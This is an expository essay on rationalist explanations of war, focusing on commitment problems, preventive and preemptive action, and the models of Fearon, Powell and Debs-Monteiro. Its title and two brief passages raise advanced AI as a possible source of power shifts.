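# Commitment problems and preventive action when rivals expect a shift in power, from interstate war to domestic factions and advanced AI

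## Why costly conflict needs explaining

Fighting destroys value, so rivals would be better off if they agreed beforehand to give each side what it would have won and shared what the fight would have destroyed. One explanation for why they fight anyway is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can prevent that. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars between states, as well as coups, purges and civil wars within them.

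Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most familiar accounts of war leave this question open. Historians often write that a government fought because it expected to gain more than it would lose. That may explain why it preferred war to the existing state of affairs, but not why it preferred war to every settlement its opponent might have offered. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, does not explain much either. Nobody stops a state from attacking, but attacking is still costly, and both sides know this in advance. Fearon accepted that leaders may be irrational, or may order wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. He set those cases aside to see what could still cause war between rational sides that bear their own costs.

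### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory or control of a government. If they fight, the fight destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what is left. A wins with probability p, so A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

Let p be 0.6 and d be 0.2. Then A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80, and the missing 0.20 is what the fight burns. A does better than fighting with any share above 0.48. B does better with any share above 0.32, which means any split that gives A less than 0.68. Every division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 therefore beats fighting for both of them. This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), writes it in general form, with x as A's share:

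p(1 − d) < x < p(1 − d) + d

The width of the range is d, so the more destructive the fight, the more room there is for a deal.

This result holds however the prize is divided today. If A now holds only 0.30, A would rather fight than go on as before, but B would rather hand over another 0.20 than fight, since that still leaves B with 0.50 instead of an expected 0.32. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, that any existing division must give at least one side more than war would, because the two sides' expected gains from war add up to less than the whole prize. Even a side that is certain to lose a war can bargain. If p is 1, A can expect 0.8 from fighting, and B may be able to keep up to 0.2 because A would have to destroy that much to take it.

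Fearon's version of the argument assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the bargaining range. None of these assumptions is very demanding. If they hold, an account of a war has to include whatever kept the two sides from finding or trusting such a bargain.

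### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

Rivals can fail to find a deal that both prefer to war because each knows things about its own forces, plans and willingness to suffer that the other cannot see. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B has a weapon that A has not heard of and puts its own chance at 0.7. A will accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total, and B no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together they want 1.04, which is more than there is. A bargaining range still exists, because the two estimates cannot both be right, but neither side can see where it lies.

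Ignorance alone does not explain war, though, because two rivals who could save a fifth of the prize by avoiding it have good reason to share what they know. But each also wants good terms. If B could get better terms by announcing that it will fight, a B with no intention of fighting would make the same announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved a version of this for a simple game in which A makes one demand and B either accepts or fights. If talking does not itself affect either side's payoffs and A does not choose its demand at random, letting B talk first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffing government would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, which may itself make war more likely.

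Fearon's historical cases show the difficulty. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in ...". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the Russian warnings did little to change minds in Berlin. In 1904 Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but it could not have proved this to the Russians without giving them a chance to spoil the plan.

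However, the evidence is stronger for hidden willingness to fight than for hidden military strength. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

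Powell's broader complaint is that private information may explain how a war starts but explains long wars badly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The standard models also imply that a side that knows exactly what its opponent wants will always prefer to concede it, however much that is, because conceding preserves the value that a fight would destroy. Powell thinks Britain did the opposite in the 1930s, making concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims and becoming readier to fight as it grew surer of them. Powell admits that this is a judgement about what would have happened under full information, but it is hard to read the British record as a case of offering too little by mistake.

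### Inability to commit

The other explanation that Fearon accepted applies even when neither side lacks information. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight, and both know this. Without a sheriff, however, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot when the other turns round. Repeated dealing keeps many traders honest, but it does not help here because the victim of a broken promise cannot retaliate.

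The gunslingers face their temptation from the start, but in other cases it develops later. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot commit to not using its new strength, so its rival may fight now.

Fearon also allowed for a third explanation, though he doubted that it mattered much in practice. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide, and if neither "all to A" nor "all to B" lies inside the bargaining range, the rivals may have nothing to agree on. Powell replies that they could draw lots. If A gets the throne with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the same odds as in a war, then before the draw A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Fighting would give them 0.48 and 0.32, so both gain from the lottery. But a loser who accepts the result gets nothing, whereas by going to war A can still expect 0.48 and B 0.32, so whichever side loses has a reason to repudiate a lottery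 that both wanted to hold. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

The same argument disposes of Fearon's assumption about gambling. Even rivals who enjoy a gamble would do better with a lottery that destroys nothing.

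Slantchev also counts three causes of war, but one of them is costly peace. The simple example assumes that peace is free, but rivals who do not trust each other often have to pay for armies year after year. If deterring an opponent forever costs more than defeating it once, a side may choose to fight even when it has full information and expects no shift in power. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war, or into "some form of dictatorial government". Powell treats costly peace as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause. His classification seems better, because rivals who could bind themselves to disarm would not have to pay for the armies.

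### Preventive and preemptive action

Inability to commit can lead to two kinds of attack that people easily confuse. One is preventive action, which means striking, purging or seizing control now because one expects to be weaker later. The oldest well-known example is Sparta's decision for war in 431 BC. According to Thucydides, the Spartans voted for war mainly because they feared the growth of Athenian power. On this account, they did not need to believe that Athens was about to attack.

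Preemptive action means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike and that whoever moves first has an advantage. Slantchev's example is the nuclear balance between 1949 and the mid-1960s, when a surprise attack by either the United States or the Soviet Union could in principle have disabled the other's weapons. A government that believed an attack was coming within hours would have had a reason to launch at once, even if it expected the long-run balance not to change. The political scientist Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive, saying that preventers want war in the short term, while preemptors do not want it but feel they have no choice.

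Even in the static example, a first-strike advantage can prevent a deal. Let f be the edge from striking first, so that A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. With f at 0.15, A can expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from a surprise attack and B can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. For neither side to gain by attacking, their shares would have to total at least 1.04, which is more than the whole prize. No settlement can meet this condition when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, which here means an f above 0.125. Some divisions would still be better for both sides than war, but under each of them at least one side would gain from a surprise attack.

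Fearon doubted that a first-mover advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he did not find them reasoning that one side would attack whatever the terms. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, and so make every other obstacle to a settlement harder to overcome. He considered preventive motives more common and more important.

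### The missing enforcer

This argument assumes that no outside authority can enforce agreements. The assumption holds between states, because no world government exists to enforce a treaty against a party that wants to break it. It seems wrong at first within a state, where courts and police enforce agreements every day.

Courts and police can enforce most agreements within a state because those agreements are not about who controls the courts and police. Suppose a ruling party and an army command settle a quarrel by agreeing that the party will govern and, in return, the army will keep its budget and its officers will be safe from prosecution. If the party later arrests the generals, they must appeal to judges the party appoints. If the generals break the agreement, the party would have to rely on the army they command to stop them. Parties, army commands and other factions (groups inside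 a state that can compete for control of it) are then in much the same position as two states.

Boix and Svolik (2009) make this point about dictatorships. Most dictators cannot rule alone and have to share power with notables, but no independent authority can guarantee that the spoils will be divided as agreed, because such an authority would itself be a check on the dictator.

Constitutional government reduces the problem but does not remove it. Goldsmith and Levinson, American legal scholars quoted on the law-review site Jotwell, observe that under constitutional law, as under international law, no one can force powerful politicians to obey a ruling they dislike. The book *Law for Leviathan* draws the same comparison, because law that binds the state has to work without a super-state above it. Powell mentions a milder form of the problem, in which one Congress cannot bind the next.

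However, factions resemble states only when they make deals that courts would struggle to enforce. A court can enforce a debt between two party leaders as easily as any other debt, but it has much more trouble enforcing a promise about who will control the court.

People now ask these questions about advanced AI because they expect it to give whoever controls it a large, sudden gain in power, perhaps enough for a small group to seize a state. Fearon and Powell built their models for other conflicts, so applying their reasoning to AI requires a separate argument.

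## How an expected shift in power defeats a deal

Whoever controls a territory or a government draws an income from it every year. A settlement over it therefore has to last, and the rivals' strength may change during that time. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found this situation in existing models of coups, secessionist wars, party politics and war between states. In all of these models, the rivals divide a new prize in every period and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure a share of all future prizes, but force destroys part of them.

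### What the weaker side can offer

In this example, two sides compete for a prize worth 1 in every period. Side 1 is weak now but expects to grow stronger, and side 2 is its rival. Side 1 would win a fight today with probability 0.3, and from the next period on with probability 0.6. A fight destroys a fifth of the prize in every period from then on, and the winner keeps the rest for good.

If they fight today, side 1 can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per period and side 2 can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Peace leaves the whole prize to divide, which is 0.20 more per period than their combined expected payoff from fighting. A permanent split of 0.34 for side 1 and 0.66 for side 2 would give each side 0.10 more per period than fighting.

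But side 1 would not keep to that split. From the next period on, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, so it will no longer accept 0.34. Side 2 will have to give it at least 0.48 and can keep at most 0.52. Side 1 can promise today to leave side 2 more than that, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise.

Side 1 can, however, pay in advance by giving up its whole share of today's prize, so that side 2 gets 1.00 instead of 0.56. It cannot pay more today because next period's income does not exist yet. Powell's argument depends on this limit. Buying off a strong rival usually costs more than one period's income, so the payments have to stretch over several periods, and during that time the paying side may grow strong enough to stop paying.

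Side 2 therefore gets 0.56 in every period if it fights. If it waits, it gets 1.00 once, then at most 0.52 in every later period. Its decision depends on how much it values later periods. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period, so that 1 received next period is worth δ today, and 1 received the period after that is worth δ². An income of 1 in every period, starting now, is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9 and 20 if δ is 0.95.

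With δ at 0.9, fighting is worth 5.60 to side 2 and waiting at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.20 = 5.68, so peace is still just possible. With δ at 0.95, fighting is worth 11.20 and waiting at most 1 + 0.95 × 10.40 = 10.88, so side 2 fights. Both sides would have done better with the permanent split, which would have been worth 13.20 to side 2 instead of 11.20, and 6.80 to side 1 instead of the 4.80 it can expect from fighting.

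### The inefficiency condition

Powell puts the same argument in general form. Let B be the value of everything there is to divide from now on, which is 1/(1 − δ). Let M1(t) be the amount that side 1 can guarantee itself from period t onwards, whatever side 2 does, and let M2(t) be the same for side 2. Game theorists call these amounts minmax payoffs. Here each side secures its amount by fighting, so if side 1 would win with probability p in period t,

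M1(t) = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

M2(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

Neither side will accept a settlement worth less than this, because it could fight instead.

In the next period side 1 will be able to secure M1(t+1). The most that it can credibly leave to side 2 from then on is B − M1(t+1), and side 2 values that today at δ[B − M1(t+1)]. Adding the whole of today's prize gives the best offer that side 1 can make:

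1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

Side 2 fights if it can secure more than that, which means if

M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

Today's prize and the discounted value of all later prizes add up to B, so 1 + δB can be replaced by B. The inequality then becomes M2(t) > B − δM1(t+1). Adding δM1(t+1) to both sides, and then subtracting M1(t) and M2(t) from both, gives the inefficiency condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

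The left side is the shift in power over one period, measured as what side 1 can secure next period, discounted to its value today, minus what it can secure now. The right side is the surplus the rivals save by not fighting. Fighting follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example with δ at 0.95, the shift is 9.12 − 4.80 = 4.32, which exceeds the surplus of 20 − 16 = 4.00. With δ at 0.9, the shift is 1.92, which is less than the surplus of 2.00.

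The condition can be seen as two claims on the same income. With δ at 0.95, side 2 can take 11.20 by fighting now, and side 1 can take an amount next period that is worth 9.12 today. These claims add up to 20.32, which is more than the 20 available to divide.

Powell proved that the result does not depend on the details of the bargaining. He considered two players whose circumstances may change from one period to the next, partly by chance. If the condition holds at some point along every course of play that avoids waste, then every equilibrium of the game is wasteful. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many other models of conflict, by contrast, have both efficient and wasteful equilibria, and they leave it unclear why sensible rivals would not settle on an efficient one.

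He allowed for chance, so side 1's rise does not have to be certain. If side 1 is equally likely to rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.3, its average is 0.6, and side 2 faces the same choice as before.

### How large the shift has to be

For rivals who care almost as much about the next period as about this one, the condition becomes much simpler. Let Δ be the expected change in side 1's chance of winning. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 gives

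Δ(1 − d) > d

With d at 0.2, the shift can defeat a deal only if Δ is greater than 0.25. If side 1 rises from 0.3 to only 0.5, side 2 can still keep 0.60 in every later period, more than the 0.56 it expects from fighting, so it can do better by waiting, however patient it is. Larger rises leave side 2 with less, and the table gives the value of δ above which no offer can stop it from fighting.

| Side 1's chance after the rise | Most that side 2 can keep in each later period | Side 2 fights if δ is above |
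|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.786 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.688 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.611 |

The threshold also depends on how destructive the fight is. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 0.11 is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 0.5. If it destroys half or more, the shift would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a change in probability.

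These are large changes for a single period. Powell doubts that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause war in this way, although he says it is extremely hard to put plausible numbers into such a simple model. He finds rapid shifts easier to see in legislatures, where a party that is usually weak wins the powers of the majority in one election and expects to lose them in the next.

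### Why patience makes fighting likelier

Side 2 keeps the peace when δ is 0.9 but fights when δ is 0.95, even though people usually expect those who care more about the future to be more cooperative. This happens because side 1 can compensate side 2 only now, while side 2's losses from peace come later. By waiting, side 2 gains 0.44 today and loses 0.04 in every later period. With δ at 0.9, all the later periods together count for 9 times as much as today, so the loss is 0.36 and side 2 does better to wait. With δ at 0.95, they count for 19 times as much, so the loss is 0.76 and side 2 does better to fight. The gain and the loss are equal when the later periods count for 11 times as much as today, which gives the δ of 0.917 in the table.

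The usual expectation comes from cases in which nobody's strength changes, such as traders who stay honest because they deal with each other repeatedly. Powell shows that his condition can never hold when strength is constant. If M1 is the same in every period, the left side of the condition is −(1 − δ)M1, which cannot be positive, and the surplus on the right cannot be negative.

### The fear of a worse peace

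Fearon had analysed preventive war in a similar way eleven years before *War as a Commitment Problem*. In his model a rising state makes a demand in every period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and p2 in every later one. War costs the declining state a fixed amount c, which it pays once. Fearon found that it attacks in the first period when

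δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, so any lasting rise in power is enough to cause war between very patient states. Powell's threshold is higher partly because in his version a fight destroys a fifth of the prize in every period, which matters however patient the states are. A one-time loss hardly matters to a state that gives almost equal weight to every future period.

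The other reason is that Fearon lets the rising state set the terms. Powell's calculation gives side 2 everything that side 1 could not take by force. Suppose instead that side 1 rises only to 0.5 but can then make demands that side 2 must either accept or fight over. Side 1 will leave side 2 only what side 2 could expect from fighting, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period. With δ at 0.95, waiting is then worth at most 1 + 19 × 0.40 = 8.60 to side 2, less than the 11.20 it expects from fighting now. So no way of bargaining can keep the peace when a shift is above Powell's threshold, and below it peace depends on who gets the surplus. Powell draws a similar lesson from a related model of territorial disputes, in which a state with more bargaining power gets more of the surplus and so is better protected against adverse shifts.

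The declining side does not have to expect an attack in either model. Fearon writes that it fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. For example, he argues that the United States fought the 1991 war over Kuwait to prevent Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms to countries that depended on it. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia.

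The declining side, side 2, also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the next period rather than accept worse terms, side 1 would gain nothing from growing stronger, and side 2 would have no reason to fight today. But in the next period, side 2 will be better off accepting the worse terms than fighting, and side 1 knows this. Both sides expect side 1 to grow stronger, and this shared expectation is part of why side 2 attacks.

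Fearon applied this reasoning to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could press harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have adopted one. However, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself. This seems right, because a government set on preventive war would not have hoped for its rival to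 back down.

### First strikes as shifts in power

Preemptive action seems to need a different explanation, since it can happen when neither side is growing. Powell shows that the same condition covers it. With f again as the edge from striking first, side 1 wins with probability p − f if side 2 attacks now, and p + f if side 2 waits and side 1 attacks. By choosing to bargain, side 2 gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this raises side 1's chance of winning by 2f. For patient rivals, 2f simply takes the place of Δ, which gives the condition already found in the static example:

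2f(1 − d) > d

Suppose that side 1's chance stays at 0.3, apart from the effect of striking first, and that f is 0.15. Side 2 can expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 per period from attacking now. If it waits, side 1 will be able to expect 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 from attacking, so side 2 can keep at most 0.64. As before, it is 0.04 short in every later period. Side 1 can expect 0.36 from attacking when it has the opportunity. If it waits, side 2 will be able to expect 0.68 from attacking, which leaves side 1 at most 0.32. Both sides therefore have a reason to attack, whereas in a preventive war only the side that expects to decline has this reason.

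The effects of an expected rise in power (Δ) and a first-strike advantage (f) add together, so patient rivals fight if (Δ + 2f)(1 − d) > d. When d is 0.2, this means they fight if Δ + 2f is above 0.25. A Δ of 0.2 would not make war unavoidable by itself, and neither would an f of 0.05, but together they bring the sum to 0.3. This supports Fearon's view that first-strike advantages matter mainly because they make other obstacles to a settlement worse.

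Not everything called an offensive advantage creates a commitment problem. Fearon separates better odds for the attacker from two other meanings of the term. First, a state may lose fewer lives and resources by attacking than by defending, which only narrows the range of settlements. Second, new weapons may make stalemate less likely and total victory or defeat more likely, which may make war less attractive to the states that care most about survival. He also sets aside cases in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to attack. Both governments then prefer peace, and he thinks they could usually reach it by talking.

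### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also works out the case of costly peace, which requires no shift in power. Suppose side 1 in the example stays at 0.3 for good, and the two armies together use up 0.22 of the prize in every period. That leaves 0.78 for the two sides to divide. Fighting would give them 0.24 and 0.56, or 0.80 in total, because the winner would no longer have a rival to guard against. At least one side must therefore do better by fighting, however they divide the 0.78.

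Let m1 and m2 be the shares of all resources that the two sides spend on deterring each other. Let a be the difference between side 1's chance of winning when it arms for war and attacks, and its chance when side 2 does so. For very patient rivals, at least one side prefers war if

d < m1 + m2 + a(1 − d)

Even when attacking brings no advantage (a = 0), one side will want to fight if the armies cost more than the war would destroy.

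Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, fits this case. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready to inflict the greater loss. But if the cost of staying ready had to continue indefinitely, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

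According to the US National Park Service, American defence spending rose from just over $13 billion in 1950 to more than $50 billion in 1953, nearly 40 percent of the federal budget. Much of the increase paid for the Korean War, but spending afterwards fell only to between $34 billion and $38 billion a year.

Eisenhower nevertheless decided against preventive war. *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954), published that August in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported his remark that it would be wrong to ignore the hydrogen bomb's influence on American thinking. In Powell's terms, the bomb raised d, which makes war less attractive even if deterrence remains expensive. Eisenhower still worried about the expense. In a later *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, he feared that Americans would tire of paying for security or that the government would have to impose dangerous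 controls on them. The 1953 letter is good evidence that a leader can reason in this way, but the United States kept paying for deterrence and did not attack.

### What the argument assumes

Fearon and Powell treat each side as a single actor that makes the decisions and bears all the costs. Powell relaxes this assumption in a separate model, where a ruling faction may choose war because winning would help it stay in power.

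They also assume that both sides know the current and future odds, which is a strong assumption about the future. If side 2's δ is 0.95 and it expects side 1 to rise to 0.6 when side 1 will rise only to 0.5, side 2 will start a fight it could have avoided. Side 1's assurances would not help, because side 1 would offer the same assurances if it were going to reach 0.6.

In these models of preventive war, only the declining side ever attacks, since a rising side gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. The German case may fit the models better than this suggests, because a state that expects to decline after a few more years of growth also has a preventive motive. Powell reports that Hitler told a meeting in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would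 peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he meant to act by then at the latest. But a preventive motive would explain a war in 1943 better than one in 1939, and Powell attributes the earlier date largely to Hitler's belief that Britain would back down over Poland.

Finally, the argument depends on the fight settling the dispute permanently. In these models the winner takes everything and keeps it, but in many real wars both sides survive and still have no one to enforce an agreement between them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem that led to it.

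This objection matters a good deal for the example. With δ at 0.95, side 2 gives up 0.44 today by fighting to gain 0.04 in every later period. Suppose the results of the fight eventually wear off, and side 2 falls back to the 0.52 it could have kept by waiting. The results would have to last at least 18 periods, counting the period of the fight itself, for fighting to be better than waiting. If side 1 could recover sooner, side 2 would do better to take the payment and wait.

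## Shifts that are gradual, chosen, hidden or negotiable

In the example, side 1's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 in a single period, and neither side can do anything about it. Most real shifts differ in at least one way. One country's economy may take decades to overtake another's, or a government may decide to build a weapon and hide the work. Rivals also change the balance of power when they give up territory, and they sometimes sign treaties to limit a shift.

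### Gradual shifts

A slow shift seems less dangerous because the two sides can revise their deal as they go. Leventoğlu and Slantchev write that a shift has to be rapid as well as large to cause war. If the rivals can adjust gradually, the rising side can extract a series of small concessions and avoid war.

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they last long enough. Powell's inefficiency condition covers only the shift over one period. But side 1 can use force at any later date, so a deal also has to survive the shift up to each of those dates. In Powell's notation, no deal can last if, for some number of periods n,

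δⁿM1(t+n) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

With n = 1, this is Powell's own condition.

Suppose that a period is a year, that δ is 0.99, and that a fight still destroys a fifth of the prize. Side 1's chance of winning starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.02 a year, reaching 0.8 after 25 years. Each yearly rise is far below the 0.25 that Powell's condition requires. Side 1 can offer at most the whole prize for 25 years, worth 22.2, and then the 0.36 a year that it could not take by force, worth 28.0 today. Side 2 still fights, because this offer is worth 50.2 in total and fighting now is worth 56.0.

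Adjusting piecemeal does not help, because side 2 loses 2.1 if it delays the fight by a year, and side 1 can offer it at most that year's prize, worth 1, in return.

The result depends heavily on patience. With δ at 0.95, the same 25-year rise allows a deal, because side 2 gives little weight to its losses in the distant future. For extremely patient rivals, speed hardly matters, and a total rise of more than 0.25 is enough to rule out a deal however long it takes.

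Krainin also found that war may begin after the shift is under way. Suppose δ is 0.99 again, but side 1's chance of winning rises by only 0.005 a year for ten years and then by 0.02 a year. In the slow years, side 2 loses a little less than 1 a year by waiting, so side 1 can compensate it. When the rise speeds up, side 2 would lose about 2.1 a year by waiting, so it fights, even though side 1's chance has already grown to 0.35. Ten years of peaceful growth would therefore have been poor evidence that the danger of war had passed.

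This weakens Powell's doubt that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause war. However, side 2 would have to foresee the military balance 25 years ahead and weigh a loss in that year more than three quarters as heavily as a loss today. Few governments can forecast that well, and their rivals have 25 years to react.

### Chosen and hidden shifts

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that large shifts in power are common, partly because states can react to them. States decide how much "butter" to sacrifice for "guns", so a state that suffers an economic shock can offset part of the effect by spending a larger share of what remains on its army. Powell finds it easier to imagine a large shift that nobody in the dispute chose when a third party changes sides. He cites Fearon and Laitin's study of 30 randomly selected civil wars, which found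 that changes in foreign support often preceded the end of a war and that most of these changes did not result from the fighting.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a state invests in weapons. A rival can therefore threaten to strike if the investment goes ahead. According to Monteiro's summary of the argument in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, peace always prevails when the investment decision is perfectly transparent. A state has no reason to make an investment that it knows its rival will see and respond to by attacking. It can still make smaller investments that its rival would not consider worth a war.

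The earlier example can show how this works. Let δ be 0.95, and suppose that side 1 will rise from 0.3 to 0.6 only if it builds a weapon, which costs it 1. Suppose also that the two sides always split the surplus from peace evenly. The payoffs are then:

| | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 does not build, side 2 does not strike | 6.80 | 13.20 |
| Side 1 builds, side 2 does not strike | 10.36 | 8.64 |
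| Side 1 does not build, side 2 strikes | 4.80 | 11.20 |
| Side 1 builds, side 2 strikes | 3.80 | 11.20 |

When side 2 can see whether side 1 is building, it will strike if side 1 builds but not otherwise. Side 1 would get 3.80 by building and 6.80 by not building, so it does not build, and there is no war.

If side 2 cannot see whether side 1 is building, this peace does not hold. Side 1 would gain by building in secret if it expected no strike, and side 2 would gain by striking if it expected side 1 to build. But if side 2 always struck, side 1 would do better not to build, and then side 2 would have no reason to strike. In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do. Side 1 builds 44 percent of the time, which leaves side 2 indifferent between striking and waiting, and side 2 strikes 78 percent of the time, which leaves side 1 indifferent about building.

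Side 2 strikes without knowing whether side 1 is building the weapon, and in 56 percent of its strikes side 1 was building nothing. Side 2 can judge the odds correctly and still strike. It knows that most of its strikes will prove unnecessary, but it accepts this because the weapon would leave it so much worse off.

Debs and Monteiro also concluded that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Suppose side 2 loses less by striking, so that its expected payoff from a strike rises from 11.20 to 12.00. Side 2 is now willing to strike on weaker suspicion. This deters side 1 more often, so it builds only 26 percent of the time, and 74 percent of strikes are mistakes that hit side 1 when it is building nothing.

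Side 2 does not need perfect information to avoid this. If it had a probability of just over 0.54 of detecting in time that side 1 was building, it could strike only when it detected this, and side 1 would still do better not to build. Inspections can therefore prevent a war even if they would miss many violations. Advanced AI could also be a shift in power that is chosen and partly hidden, although Debs and Monteiro did not write about AI.

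They illustrated the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On their account, the United States did not know whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons, feared that it would find out too late to act, and expected the war to be cheap. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, expressed that fear in September 2002 when she said, "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

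The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the model's prediction that a strong state may attack a weaker one that is not building nuclear weapons. The timing fits less well. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. This better information should have made a strike less attractive. Debs and Monteiro's argument can still explain the invasion if American leaders distrusted inspections, which they had some reason to do because inspectors had missed an Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991. But the United States had also made removing Saddam Hussein its stated policy in 1998, and leaders who wanted him gone anyway might have used the uncertainty to justify the war. The case shows that rational leaders can attack a state that is not building nuclear weapons, but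 it is weak evidence that uncertainty about weapons caused this war.

### Concessions that shift power

Power can also shift because one side gives something up. A state that cedes territory loses the people, taxes and defensible ground that come with it, and its rival gains them. A state may therefore fear that one concession will lead to another until it has nothing left.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asked whether the fear that conceding now will weaken a state later leads to war. In his model, two states share a territory of size 1. In each period, state 1 proposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. State 1's chance of winning depends on x, its share in the previous period, so if state 2 accepts a loss now, it will be weaker when the next demand comes.

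Fearon found that there is no war as long as the chance of winning changes smoothly with territory. State 1 takes a little in each period, and state 2 lets it. In the simplest case, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the slice that state 1 takes is

c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost state 2. With δ at 0.9 and c at 1, the slice is 0.01. Losing that much for good costs state 2 0.10 in total. By accepting the loss, state 2 puts off a war for one period, and this delay is also worth 0.10. The same comparison comes up in every period, so a state 2 that starts with half the territory loses all of it in 50 periods without ever finding a slice worth fighting over.

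However, state 2 resists more than it would if territory had no effect on power. It gives up 0.10 over ten periods instead of all at once.

If territory has only a weak effect on the odds of winning, the process ends in a stable division rather than elimination. Suppose each extra 0.10 of territory raises a state's chance of winning by 0.05. Starting from an even division, state 1's share grows by less and less and levels off near 0.70. By then, state 2 has lost territory faster than military power, so it can credibly refuse to give up any more.

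If territory has a strong effect on the chance of winning, small differences in territory grow. Suppose each extra 0.10 of the territory raises that chance by 0.20, which puts the tipping point at 0.40. If state 1 starts with more than that, it eventually takes everything, but if it starts with less, it has to keep making concessions until it holds about 0.10, too little for state 2 to fight over. Fearon calls this case offence dominance, and the case where territory has a weak effect defence dominance. He showed that similar patterns appear under many other bargaining rules, provided that each state can always choose to fight and territory keeps moving in one direction.

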